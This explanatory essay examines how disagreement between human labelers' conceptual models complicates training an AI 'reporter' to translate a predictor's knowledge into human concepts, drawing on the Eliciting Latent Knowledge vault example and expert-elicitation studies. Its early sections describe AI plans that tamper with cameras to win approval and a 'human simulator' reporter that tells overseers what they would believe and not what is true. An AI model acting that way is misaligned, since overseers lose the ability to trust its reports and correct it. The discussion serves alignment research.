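# Differences between human overseers and what they mean for teaching an AI to answer in human concepts

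## What the AI is asked to learn, and from whose concepts

Oversight of an AI system is the work people do to check and correct it, both during training and after release. Much of this work relies on human judgement. People look at examples and say what is true in each, or which of two results is better, and developers train the system to match those judgements. An *overseer* is a person who makes these judgements, and a *labeler* is an overseer who gives them as labels on examples.

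Overseeing an AI gets harder once it has information that its overseers lack. A model that predicts what a camera will show may track facts about the scene that no viewer could detect, and it may represent them in terms that match no human word. Some oversight schemes therefore train an AI to translate what it has learned into the concepts of the people who label its training data. Labeling projects commonly employ many people, though the schemes' designers usually write of "the human" and "the human's" concepts. Even two people who know a subject equally well can have different *conceptual models* of it. A person's conceptual model consists of the variables they think with, how they believe those variables depend on one another, and how strongly. Because these models can differ, a scheme that translates into human concepts has to translate into those of a particular person.

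### A Bayesian network in three variables

A *Bayesian network* is one exact way to write down a conceptual model. It consists of a graph of variables joined by arrows and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

A hypothetical guard watches a diamond in a vault through a camera. The guard thinks with three yes-or-no variables: whether the diamond is on its pedestal (D), whether somebody has tampered with the camera (T), and whether the screen shows a diamond (C). In the guard's view, D and T are independent and both affect C, so the graph has two arrows, D → C and T → C. The guard gives D a probability of 0.90 and T a probability of 0.05. C needs a table with a row for each combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it.

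| Diamond on pedestal (D) | Tampering (T) | Probability that the screen shows a diamond (C) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.98 |
| yes | yes | 1.00 |
| no | no | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 1.00 |

The variables and arrows are the network's *structure*, and the six probabilities are its *parameters*. Together they fix the probability of every complete state of affairs, which is the product of one entry from each table: P(D, T, C) = P(D) × P(T) × P(C | D, T). The chance that the diamond is gone, somebody has tampered and the screen still shows a diamond is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1.00, or 0.005. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a Bayesian network by this product rule, for any number of variables. An equivalent condition is that once you know the values of a variable's parents, learning about any other variable that isn't downstream of it doesn't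 change its probability.

The guard can also reason backwards from the screen to the vault. If the screen shows a diamond, four situations could have produced that picture, and their probabilities add up to about 0.889. The two in which the diamond is gone contribute 0.00595, so the guard should lower the estimated chance of a missing diamond from 10% to roughly 0.7%. If the guard then learns that somebody tampered with the camera, the estimate returns to 10%, because a tampered camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there. The tables don't list these results, but both can be calculated from the six numbers they contain.

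With only three variables, the network saves almost nothing, because a complete list of probabilities would take only seven numbers. For twenty yes-or-no variables, a complete list takes 1,048,575 numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160, few enough for a patient expert to estimate.

### The predictor, the reporter and two ways to fit the labels

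Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, built a research problem around a vault of this sort in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the first part of a video and a planned sequence of actions and predicts the rest of the video. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted video pleases the people in charge.

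Many of the candidate plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or make the camera show a diamond whatever happens. In those cases, the predicted video looks perfect and people approve the plan. To predict that video correctly, the predictor's internal state must contain some information about the tampering. The authors call getting such information out *eliciting latent knowledge*. They don't think extra cameras solve the problem, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too, and they dislike the prospect of a constant race to install sensors against one's own security system.

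The starting proposal is a *reporter*, a second component trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. Its training examples come from easy situations, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happened. People answer the questions, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Developers then hope it keeps answering correctly in situations where people cannot tell what happened.

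To find out how that hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues work through a test case in which the predictor and the labelers both reason with Bayesian networks. The predictor uses a very large network. It fixes the variables for the early video and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later video. The labelers use a smaller network and infer the values of its variables after watching the whole recording. Christiano and colleagues grant that real minds and AI models are messier than this, and that backwards inference in a large network can be prohibitively slow. They argue that a training method should work in a case this simple before anyone trusts it with a harder one.

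In the test case, developers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which takes what is true according to the predictor and puts it in the human's concepts. In the authors' example, a person may have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable to whichever option covers that spot. A *human-concept mapping* is a function of this kind, from an AI's internal state to the values of the variables a human thinks with.

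The worrying kind of reporter is a *human simulator*, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and outputs what a human would conclude from the visible evidence. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera. In the guard's network, a direct translator sets D to "no" and T to "yes". A human simulator enters the picture on the screen into the guard's tables and reports a diamond on the pedestal, with 99.3% confidence.

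On the training examples, people could see what happened, so their conclusions were correct and both reporters reproduce every label. (Where labelers do make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies those mistakes.) Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its error on the labels, so the labels do not favor either reporter when both have equal error.

Something other than the labels would have to decide between the translator and the simulator. Christiano and colleagues argue that a preference for the simpler program can stop favoring the translator as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain the whole human network and a method of inference, while the translator needs only a function for each concept, but those functions can grow without limit as the predictor's network grows, and the human network stays the same size. Their example is the Game of Life, a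 grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks single cells. The imagined humans see only total counts over large blocks of the grid and think in terms of objects, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. To answer whether that object is at a given place, the translator adds up the probability of every cell history that contains the matching pattern there. As the objects are made of more cells, the list of patterns grows in step with the cell count and the human rules for objects grow more slowly, so at some size the simulator becomes the simpler program.

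In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a prize contest for ways around such counterexamples. It drew 197 proposals, and the center paid $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions.

### One network for every labeler

All of this assumes a definite human network to translate into. Christiano and colleagues refer to labelers in the plural but give them a single "human Bayes net". The Game of Life example likewise has one table of objects for all its inhabitants. They also concede that they cannot say precisely what the mapping should be. Intuitively, they suggest, the predictor's network corresponds to reality in some way, reality corresponds to the human's network in some way, and a direct translator combines the two correspondences. The second correspondence is with a particular person's variables.

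At one point they do give two people separate roles. To get labels that a human simulator would fail to match, they suggest that a trusted *operator* run the vault by hand, try to fool an *observer*, and supply the labels. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong.

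The fix fails according to the paper's own analysis. A reporter could simulate an ideally thorough human who checks all hundred weaknesses, and its answers would then match the operator's labels whenever the predictor had noticed the trick. This works because the operator devised the plan within the same human network that the observer uses, so the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. The two share a model but differ in what occurred to them.

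In a footnote to this passage, the authors explicitly "assume that all humans use the same Bayes net". They add that if people understand different things, one can collect labels from many people, with each person labeling the cases they understand. "Human Bayes net" then stands for "some kind of informal combination of all of the models". They do not specify how the models are combined, and they do not expect the combination to change the basic picture.

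That is a sensible position for gaps in knowledge. An electrician labels the scenes that depend on wiring, a locksmith labels the scenes that depend on locks, and the combined network is larger than either of theirs. But the position gives no guidance for a scene that both understand completely and label in opposite ways. The paper's practical advice for a real system has the same limitation. It recommends gathering data from "different people who might make different mistakes", which implies that when labelers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Another footnote extends the discussion to AI that acts for a firm or a group of friends, but it is about whose decisions the AI should serve. Many disputes over meaning also never come up, because the paper considers only questions with an unambiguous answer.

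Newer statements of the problem still assume a single human. Friedl and colleagues formalise it with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score that training maximises. Each question is about one variable, identified by its unique name, and an honest answer is the value that the agent's own model rates most probable. They prove that training can fail in the way the vault story suggested. Suppose the score rewards agreement with an evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents equally capable in training may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. The theorem covers strategies that rely only on the agent's behaviour, so it may not apply to methods that inspect the agent's internals.

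The proof has one evaluator, who has a correct model of the world. It also assumes that the agent and developers share one set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. Friedl and colleagues list these last two assumptions as limitations because human and AI concepts may differ. The assumptions also rule out disagreement about a label between two well-informed people, since evaluators with the same correct model and the same observations would make the same best guess unless two guesses are equally good.

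*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) again contrasts a direct translator with a simulator of "a human judge". It proposes showing a language model many grades of oversight during training, so that developers can later ask for behaviour fit for an ideal evaluator. Such a scale can rank evaluators by how reliable their oversight is, but two fully informed people who use a word differently could have the same rank.

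### Four ways two overseers can differ

A second, equally experienced guard joins the first. Their networks can differ in several places, and the consequences for a reporter depend on where they differ.

Overseers may think with different *variables*. The new guard has a variable for whether an employee is helping the thieves, which the old guard has never considered. Only a mapping into the new guard's model has to give that variable a value.

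Two guards may both have a variable called "tampering" but draw its boundary in different places. If a cleaner knocks the camera askew, one guard counts it as tampering, while the other reserves the word for deliberate acts. Their graphs look identical, so the difference is easy to miss. Christiano and colleagues have a similar worry that when an AI revises a person's network, a variable may stay in place while its meaning changes, which is as bad as the variable disappearing, and worse if nobody notices. The same change in meaning can occur between two labelers without any AI.

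They may draw different *arrows*. Say the new guard believes that thieves who take the diamond often tamper with the camera, and that nobody else does. That adds an arrow from D to T. Suppose the new guard puts the chance of tampering at 50% if the diamond is gone and zero if it is there. The overall rate of tampering is still 5%, and the guards still agree on how often diamonds vanish and how cameras behave. But when the screen shows a diamond, the new guard should put the chance that it is gone at 5.4%, about eight times the old guard's 0.7%.

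Or they may agree on the whole structure but put different *probabilities* in the tables. Suppose the new guard has the old guard's graph but puts the chance of tampering at 20% instead of 5%. After seeing the same picture, the new guard is 97.7% sure the diamond is there, and the old guard is 99.3% sure. If the project tells labelers to answer only when they are at least 99% sure, the old guard writes "yes" and the new guard skips the question.

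Arrows and probabilities matter most when facts are missing. If both guards saw the entire history of the vault, their disagreements about arrows and probabilities would mostly stop affecting their answers, because neither would have anything left to infer. A direct translator works from the predictor's fuller information, so it needs the functions that define the human's concepts but not the human's beliefs about how those concepts relate. Differences in arrows and probabilities therefore mainly change what a human simulator would output, while differences in variables and boundaries change what a direct translator should output.

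The division is not perfectly clean. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma causes flu and an AI that models viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the overseers attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, they want it to say that miasma was absent. Here the concept gets its meaning from its place in the overseers' model. Two people who believed that miasma had different effects could therefore need different mappings, even if both knew all the facts.

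### The diamond that came back

Overseers who know the same facts can still disagree about where a concept's boundary lies. Somebody takes the diamond out of the vault in the afternoon and puts it back, undamaged, before evening. Overseers A and B both know this and have to label whether the diamond was kept safe. A says yes because it is there now, while B says no because it left the vault.

Neither overseer is confused. A might think like an insurer, who pays out if the stone is lost, and B like a museum registrar, who has to vouch for where it has been. If we divide the day into n moments and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ record whether the diamond was in the vault at each one (1 for yes, 0 for no), then A's "kept safe" is the last entry, xₙ, and B's is the smallest entry.

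| What happened | Kept safe, for A | Kept safe, for B |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond never left the vault | yes | yes |
| Somebody took it and kept it | no | no |
| Somebody took it out and put it back | yes | no |

If the training examples contain only the first two histories, A and B give identical labels, so nobody has reason to suspect that their concepts differ. A mapping into A's concept and a mapping into B's concept fit those labels equally well, but they give different answers the first time a diamond comes back. This resembles the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that both candidates here are direct translators. Each faithfully reports what the predictor represents as true, in a real person's concept. Someone has to specify whose "kept safe" the reporter should output. Better cameras or a cure for human simulation would not settle this, since nothing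 about the case is hidden from either overseer.

The 2021 report includes a similar case, in which somebody replaces a chair at 7:05 with another that looks exactly like it. Christiano and colleagues hold that it would be plainly wrong for a reporter to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. When the chair is replaced piece by piece, like the ship of Theseus, they do not much care whether the reporter calls the result "the same", as long as it can tell apart the possible histories behind the unchanged appearance. A reporter that told A and B the diamond's history would satisfy them both. The label "kept safe" is a summary of that history, and A and B summarize it differently.

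Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that bears on how much one person's answer reveals about another's. They consider two agents, such as a human and an AI or "humans from different cultures", who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different hidden variables. The first agent wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable he uses. If the observations are split into parts, the guarantee requires that the parts be independent of one another given her variable, and that each part alone be enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, because it can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are independent once it is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable meeting both conditions is always a function of the other agent's variable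 and that, without further constraints, no other kind is guaranteed to be.

Neither version of "kept safe" has the second property. If the day is split into morning and evening, the evening settles A's answer but the morning does not, and B's answer can depend on both. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee here. The table is consistent with this, since a "yes" from B implies a "yes" from A, but a "yes" from A leaves B's answer open. Someone with the full history can work out both answers, but someone with only A's labels cannot recover B's.

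Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason not to expect this everywhere. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if people did not already divide up the world in much the same way, and they see ample evidence that concepts converge between people. This argument is persuasive for a word like "diamond" but weaker for "kept safe", where A and B agree about every object and event in the vault and differ only over which of those objects and events are relevant to whether something is "kept safe".

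## How much difference to expect: the record of experts' Bayesian networks

Overseers A and B are invented, so the size of their disagreement doesn't show how much real people differ. Evidence about real people comes mostly from engineers who build Bayesian networks from expert knowledge. They turn to experts when data are scarce, as with a rare disease or a new industry. An engineer interviews a specialist, draws the variables and arrows the specialist describes, and then asks for the probabilities one at a time. This procedure, called *elicitation*, records a person's conceptual model so that others can compare it with somebody else's.

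Few projects make that comparison. Most work with a single expert or a handful, because building a network takes everyone involved a lot of time. A network built with one expert contains that person's beliefs, however many people use it.

### Thirty-eight experts on sick pigs

Classical swine fever is a viral disease that spreads quickly among pigs and is hard to recognise early, because its first signs also occur in other illnesses. A Dutch team built a network that computes the probability that the virus is present from the signs a vet sees on a farm. It has 32 variables and more than 1,100 conditional probabilities, all of which came from a single Dutch expert.

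The team meant the network for use across the European Union, so van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2012), in *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, checked whether experts elsewhere would have given similar numbers. Between December 2006 and May 2007 they attended project meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland and questioned 38 specialists, from practising pig vets to researchers who run infection experiments. They asked how likely a disease is to produce a given sign, a probability that should be the same in every country.

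Each question was a short description of a pig beside a vertical line that ran from 0 to 100. The line had seven numbers along one side and seven phrases along the other, from "(almost) impossible" to "(almost) certain". The experts marked the line, and the researchers measured the mark's position. A few experts circled a phrase instead, and the researchers left those answers out of the numerical analysis because a phrase covers a range of probabilities. They ended up with 58 complete series of answers, 29 for a group of four related questions and 29 for a pair.

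| How likely is the sign in this pig? | Dutch expert | Range of the other experts | Their mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, early swine fever only | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.58 (0.25) |
| Tear marks, swine fever and a respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.67 (0.27) |
| Tear marks, swine fever and an intestinal infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.56 (0.23) |
| Tear marks, swine fever and both other infections | 0.66 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.72 (0.21) |
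| Snivelling, infection of the upper airways | 0.20 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Snivelling, no infection of the upper airways | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.30 (0.25) |

The experts' answers vary widely. One expert thought tear marks were rare in pigs with early swine fever, while another thought almost all such pigs would have them. On both snivelling questions, the Dutch expert's answer is lower than every answer from the other six countries.

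These gaps change what a vet should conclude from the same animal. For example, a vet might give a pig a 10% chance of an upper-airway infection, then notice that it snivels. The Dutch expert considers snivelling 20 times as likely with the infection as without it, which raises the chance of infection to 69%. If we use the other experts' means instead, snivelling is only about 2.5 times as likely, and the chance rises to about 22%.

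The experts agreed much better about order. Common veterinary knowledge suggests that tear marks are least likely with swine fever alone, and increasingly likely with an added intestinal infection, an added respiratory infection, and both. Of the 29 complete series, 18 followed that order. Four numbers in random order would follow it once in 24 times, so chance would produce about one such series. For the pair of snivelling questions, 28 of 29 experts gave the higher number to the infected pig, compared with the 14 or 15 expected by chance.

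Ties complicate the comparison a little, since van der Gaag and colleagues counted equal numbers as following the order. Someone who put each of the four marks at random at one of two heights would pass 5 times in 16, half the rate they observed. But the questions came in an order that required the expert to go up, then down, then up again, so nobody could pass by marking each line higher than the last. Of the 11 series that failed, six contained a step in the right direction that was too large or too small.

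Agreement about order is still a modest achievement, because it is easy to guess that an infected pig snivels more than a healthy one. The Dutch expert's estimates and the means of the other experts' estimates agree on that too, yet they lead to 69% and 22%.

### Why the marks were so far apart

The paper suggests that differences in experience are the most likely reason. Another possible reason is *anchoring*, people's habit of starting from a number already in mind and adjusting it too little. An expert who recalls a high number for the first question tends to give high numbers for the related ones, so a single difference in memory can produce four differences in the answers. In some countries the experts gave similar answers, perhaps because they had similar training or because someone in the room said aloud that a sign was quite likely.

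The Dutch expert had worked on the network for more than two years, could ask about anything unclear in one-to-one sessions, and had learned to treat any variable that a question left out as unknown. The other experts heard about this rule in a group lecture, and the authors suspect that some of them assumed a default value instead. An expert who pictures an otherwise healthy pig is answering a different question from one who averages over all pigs, even if they have seen the same animals and remember them equally well.

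Experts from one country, labelled C, gave a mean of 0.21 on the first question, while the means of the other countries ran from 0.56 to 0.75. In pairwise comparisons, every statistically significant difference involved country C. Its experts said that swine fever did not exist in their country, which may have made the questions hard to answer. A moderator also translated the questions during the meeting, and a native speaker who later listened to the recording found that the translations were not always accurate. The authors think the experts may have answered the first question with the probability of *not* seeing tear marks, in which case their real mean would be 0.79, close to the others.

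The order of country C's answers counts against this explanation. Its means for the four tear-mark questions rise from 0.21 with swine fever alone to 0.43 with both other infections as well. If its experts had been giving the probability of not seeing tear marks, the means should have fallen. A mistranslation also would not account for most of the spread. Without country C, the answers to the first question still range from 0.15 to 0.95, and the standard deviation falls only from 0.25 to 0.20.

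Some of the spread may come from the marked line. Renooij (2001), in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, describes such scales as quick and easy to use but inaccurate, partly because people's answers drift toward the middle. An evenly spaced line also leaves almost no room for very small probabilities. The Dutch expert's 0.01 for snivelling without an infection would be only one hundredth of the line's length from the end. Drift toward the middle could explain part of the gap between that number and the other experts' mean of 0.30, but it could hardly explain an answer of 0.96.

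Renooij also describes checking whether experts would give the same numbers when asked again, and notes that people building large networks rarely have time for it. The swine fever experts answered during a single meeting, so their answers mix lasting differences between people with variation that would appear if the same person marked the same line a week later. Van der Gaag and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could establish where the differences came from.

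### Separate maps of the same system

Engineers generally find that experts can describe a network's variables and arrows without much trouble, but that the probabilities are far harder to get. Two experts who both draw arrows easily may still draw different ones.

Kaikkonen, Helle and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Approach to Determining the Environmental Risks of Seabed Mining*, interviewed 11 experts separately about mining metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Baltic Sea. All considered the same scenario, in which a dredger works through one square kilometre of seabed at least 40 metres down. Three marine geologists, interviewed first, helped determine which physical changes the mining would cause, such as clouds of sediment, underwater noise and the release of toxic substances. Eight ecologists then described which parts of the ecosystem those changes would affect. Each interview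 took two to three hours and produced a causal map, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects.

The individual maps had between 8 and 24 variables. Kaikkonen and colleagues found no contradictions in the direction of the arrows, and attributed the differences to how many variables the experts included and how much detail they gave. They then merged the maps, keeping every variable and arrow that wasn't redundant, and let the experts comment on the result. The merged map had 96 arrows and 53 variables, more than twice as many variables as the largest individual map.

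This resembles the example of the electrician and the locksmith, whose separate knowledge adds up to a larger network. The conditions also favoured agreement, because everyone began with the same scenario and the ecologists began with the same list of physical changes. In most interviews the researcher drew the map while the expert talked, which probably made the maps more alike. The size of a map did not simply reflect what its expert knew. The researchers had expected experts to give more detail about the species they studied, but the number of variables and arrows seemed to depend mainly on whether the expert had done a mapping exercise before.

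The merging may also have hidden some disagreement. Before combining the maps, the researchers grouped similar terms, so that "polychaetes", "annelids" and "worms" all became "mobile infauna", animals that move about within the sediment. But polychaetes are only one kind of annelid, and many worms are not annelids. The grouping made sense for a model of mining damage, but it removed differences over what a term covers, like the one between A and B over "kept safe".

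When people choose their variables freely, their maps can look very different. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, collected maps of the western Baltic cod fishery from 33 fishers, tourism representatives, NGO campaigners, managers and scientists in Germany, all with more than five years' involvement. Participants named the concepts they considered relevant, drew arrows between them, and gave each arrow a strength from −1 to +1. The maps record which variables a person thinks with and how the person connects them, but they are not Bayesian networks because they contain no probabilities.

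To compare two maps, the authors combined two measures. One compares the overall pattern of connections and their strengths. The other is the *Jaccard distance*, which counts how many arrows the maps share:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (arrows in both maps ÷ arrows in at least one map)

In all five groups, people's maps were on average closer to those of their own group than to those of outsiders. The difference was statistically significant for the campaigners, the scientists and the tourism representatives, though there were only four tourism representatives. These tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 33 people form 528 pairs and each person appears in 32 of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

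Two people's maps can be far apart even when the people don't disagree. Suppose one person draws 10 arrows and another draws the same 10 and 30 more. They share 10 arrows out of 40, so their Jaccard distance is 0.75, yet the second person accepts every arrow the first person drew. A missing arrow in a finished Bayesian network means that one variable does not directly depend on another, but in a sketch from an interview it may only mean that the subject never came up.

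The amount of difference researchers find also depends on how they ask. Aminpour and colleagues discuss a 2017 study of a marine food web, by Stier and colleagues, in which experts' views did not divide by type of expertise (local, scientific or traditional). They suggest that this happened because the researchers supplied a standard list of concepts, which left people less room to express their own ways of thinking. If they are right, a labeling project can miss differences between people for the same reason, since its instructions fix the categories in advance.

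Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, fixed the variables and asked people only about the arrows. They used Asia, a standard teaching network with eight arrows and eight variables, including smoking, a visit to Asia, tuberculosis and shortness of breath. Twenty people read descriptions of the variables and judged them in pairs without seeing the network. Some were confident in almost all their answers, while others varied a great deal from question to question. The participants broadly agreed about some pairs but not about others.

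The published charts show the size of each score but not its sign, so two people who are equally sure of opposite arrows would look identical. Readers therefore can't tell from the charts how often people contradicted each other about direction. Lin and colleagues call the participants "expert informants" but describe no medical qualifications, so this may be closer to a test of ordinary labelers than of specialists.

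Their survey does show how easily wording could create a difference. It asked in one set of questions whether one variable *directly* influences another, and in a second set whether it has any influence, direct or indirect. Someone who believes that smoking causes shortness of breath only through lung disease should answer "no" to the direct question and "yes" to the general one. Two people who both believe this will answer the direct question differently if one misses the word "directly".

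Experts' probabilities do diverge sharply, at least among the swine fever experts. Two people who put the same probability at 0.15 and 0.95 contradict each other, and one table can't hold both numbers. The evidence on arrows is weaker, and it suggests that experts address different parts of a problem more than they contradict each other. Of these studies, only the seabed one reports on contradictions about direction, and it found none. The fishery maps do differ from person to person, but the measure doesn't separate disagreement from omission.

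### Different graphs, similar estimates

Two experts may draw different graphs and still reach the same conclusion. Dee, Kimmel and colleagues, in *From open science to credible science*, tested this with an experiment in the grasslands of New Mexico, where shelters had blocked 66% of the growing season's rain for more than seven years. They wanted to know how much the drought reduced plant growth, and how much of that reduction was due to drier soil. Two of the coauthors, both specialists in the field, drew separate causal graphs of the system.

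The two experts produced different graphs, although they had the same question and both had to include soil moisture. The difference matters because the experimenters did not directly control soil moisture. To isolate its effect on growth, an analyst has to adjust for other things that influence both moisture and growth, and uses the graph to identify them. With one graph, the analyst would adjust for the vegetation and soil as they were before the experiment, and with the other, for annual rainfall, average temperature and the initial plant cover.

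| Estimated effect on plant growth (95% interval) | Using the first graph | Using the second graph |
|---|---|---|
| All effects of the drought | −87.60 (−101.83 to −73.57) | −88.40 (−98.02 to −78.93) |
| The part that works through soil moisture | −1.68 (−11.32 to 8.44) | 0.78 (−4.17 to 5.84) |

The estimates in the top row differ by less than 1%. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because the experimenters assigned the shelters at random. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated plots comparable, so the estimate of the total effect hardly depends on whose graph is used.

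The bottom row is a better test. Neither analysis found evidence that the drought worked through soil moisture, so on this point the two experts' graphs led to the same conclusion. But the intervals are wide, and Dee and colleagues say that the study had too little data for this question. They also calculate that an unmeasured factor that accounted for only about 3% of the remaining variation in both moisture and growth could double the estimate. Several variables in the graphs, such as soil texture, had not been measured, so the analyses differed less than the graphs did. Because both tests were weak, their agreement does not establish that the difference between the graphs is harmless.

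In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) used the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart treatments, to ask whether taking the placebo faithfully made patients less likely to die. A pill with no active ingredient should make little difference, so researchers are confident about the true effect, which makes this a useful test case. The team built several causal graphs, using different methods to choose the variables and arrows, and used each graph to decide which patient characteristics to adjust for.

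Adjusting only for characteristics recorded at the start of the trial produced similar estimates whichever graph was used, and all of them were biased. When the adjustment also included characteristics that changed during the trial, some graphs did better than others. The best results came from a graph whose makers had started by listing everything that predicts death.

The simpler analyses shared an error, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Overseers whose different models all lead to the same label could also share an error. The comparison is limited because the graphs represent different methods of construction rather than the views of independent experts.

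### How much the probabilities matter

If experts can differ by 0.8 on a single probability, it matters a great deal how much such a difference changes the answers. A *sensitivity function* gives the probability of an answer as one number in the network's tables varies and the others stay fixed. Its slope at the number's current value, the *sensitivity value*, shows roughly how much a small change in that number changes the answer. An example in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) has sensitivity values of 0.015 and 0.060 for two table entries, so changing either entry by 0.10 would change the answer by at most 0.006.

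We can do the same for the guard who watches the vault. Let t be the guard's probability of tampering. Once the screen shows a diamond, the probability that the real one is gone is

f(t) = 0.10 × (0.01 + 0.99t) ÷ [0.10 × (0.01 + 0.99t) + 0.90 × (0.98 + 0.02t)]

At the old guard's value of t = 0.05, the answer is about 0.7% and the slope is about 0.11. Raising t to 0.20 brings the answer to 2.3%, an increase of less than two percentage points that more than triples the estimated risk of a theft. Whether that is a small change depends on what the estimate is for.

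A small change in a network's numbers matters more when the answer is a label and is close to the boundary with another label. *The YODO algorithm* (2023) gives a method for finding how far each number can move before the most likely answer changes, and applies it to a network about loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic. For a question about people with little loneliness, one of the network's probabilities could fall from 0.96 to 0.56 without changing the most likely answer. For a question about the age of very lonely people, a minor change to any one of many numbers in the same network would switch the answer from people of 25 and over to people under 25. How sensitive a network is to small changes therefore depends on the question.

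Two experiments on a medical system called Pathfinder changed all the numbers at once, which is closer to replacing one expert with another. Pathfinder uses one expert's probabilities to diagnose 63 diseases of the lymph nodes from more than 100 symptoms. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, presented in 1990, Ng and Abramson added random noise to the probabilities that link diseases to symptoms and tested the result on 60 cases with known diagnoses. Accuracy fell steeply even with little noise, the opposite of what they had expected. They published a correction the next year.

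| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct diagnoses, 1990 | Correct diagnoses, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The original experiment had also altered probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. If a disease never causes a certain symptom, then seeing the symptom rules that disease out. If the 0 becomes 0.02, the disease is a candidate again. The new experiment left zeros and ones unchanged and added the noise to the *log-odds* of every other probability, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which shifts probabilities near 0 and 1 less than those in the middle.

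The two columns therefore use different scales. A shift of 0.25 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, so the bottom right entry is best compared with the 1990 result for noise of 0.05. Even then, the figures are 90.3% and 70.7%. Two experts who say "never" and "hardly ever" can disagree more seriously than two who say 0.4 and 0.6. This disagreement is easy to miss on the swine fever scale, because its top mark stood for both "certain" and "almost certain".

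Real experts differ by much more than this noise. In log-odds, their answers to the first swine fever question have a standard deviation of about 1.2, nearly five times the largest value in the table. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues tested even larger noise in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996), using three networks for liver and bile diseases with 42 to 245 variables. The smallest amount of noise they added was almost twice the spread among the swine fever experts. They generated test patients from the full, unaltered network and measured the average probability that the noisy versions assigned to each patient's true condition.

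Performance fell only modestly, except at the most extreme noise. Henrion and colleagues conclude that getting the variables and their connections right matters more than having precise numbers. One reason is that a patient with many findings often has a nearly certain diagnosis, and noise in the inputs barely moves a probability already near 0 or 1. Ng and Abramson had noticed that hairy cell leukemia, which doctors recognise by a single feature, was easy to misdiagnose once noise affected that feature, while diagnoses of diseases with many features were less affected.

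The other reason, less comforting for a labeling project, is that a system's errors can cancel out in the average probability it gives to the truth. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. One system always reports a 0.7 probability of disease. Another reports 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random. Both give the truth an average probability of 0.58.

If both systems must answer yes or no, the steady one always answers yes and is right 70% of the time. The erratic one answers yes half the time and is right only 50% of the time. If its two reports came from two overseers, those overseers would disagree about every patient in the group. Averages over many cases can therefore look robust even when individual labels conflict.

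Experts' errors may not cancel. These experiments added independent noise to each probability, but anchoring would push a person's answers up or down together. The Dutch swine fever expert's numbers were below the other experts' means on all six questions. Henrion and colleagues warn that they did not test such systematic biases. They add that their results concern diagnosis, where one reasons from signs back to causes, and that predictions may be more sensitive.

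### From building models to giving labels

These studies are all small, involving 38 pig specialists, 11 marine scientists, 20 survey participants, 33 people connected with one fishery, and two ecologists. The researchers found the participants through meetings, contacts and their own author lists, so the results don't indicate how often experts in general would disagree. The studies also cover only a few subjects, nearly all in biology and medicine.

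Building a model is also a different task from labeling examples. The swine fever experts had to imagine a class of pigs and estimate how many would have tear marks, while a labeler looks at one pig. Two experts who gave estimates of 0.15 and 0.95 might look at the same pig and immediately agree that it has tear marks. They would disagree again only if they couldn't see its face and had to guess from its other symptoms.

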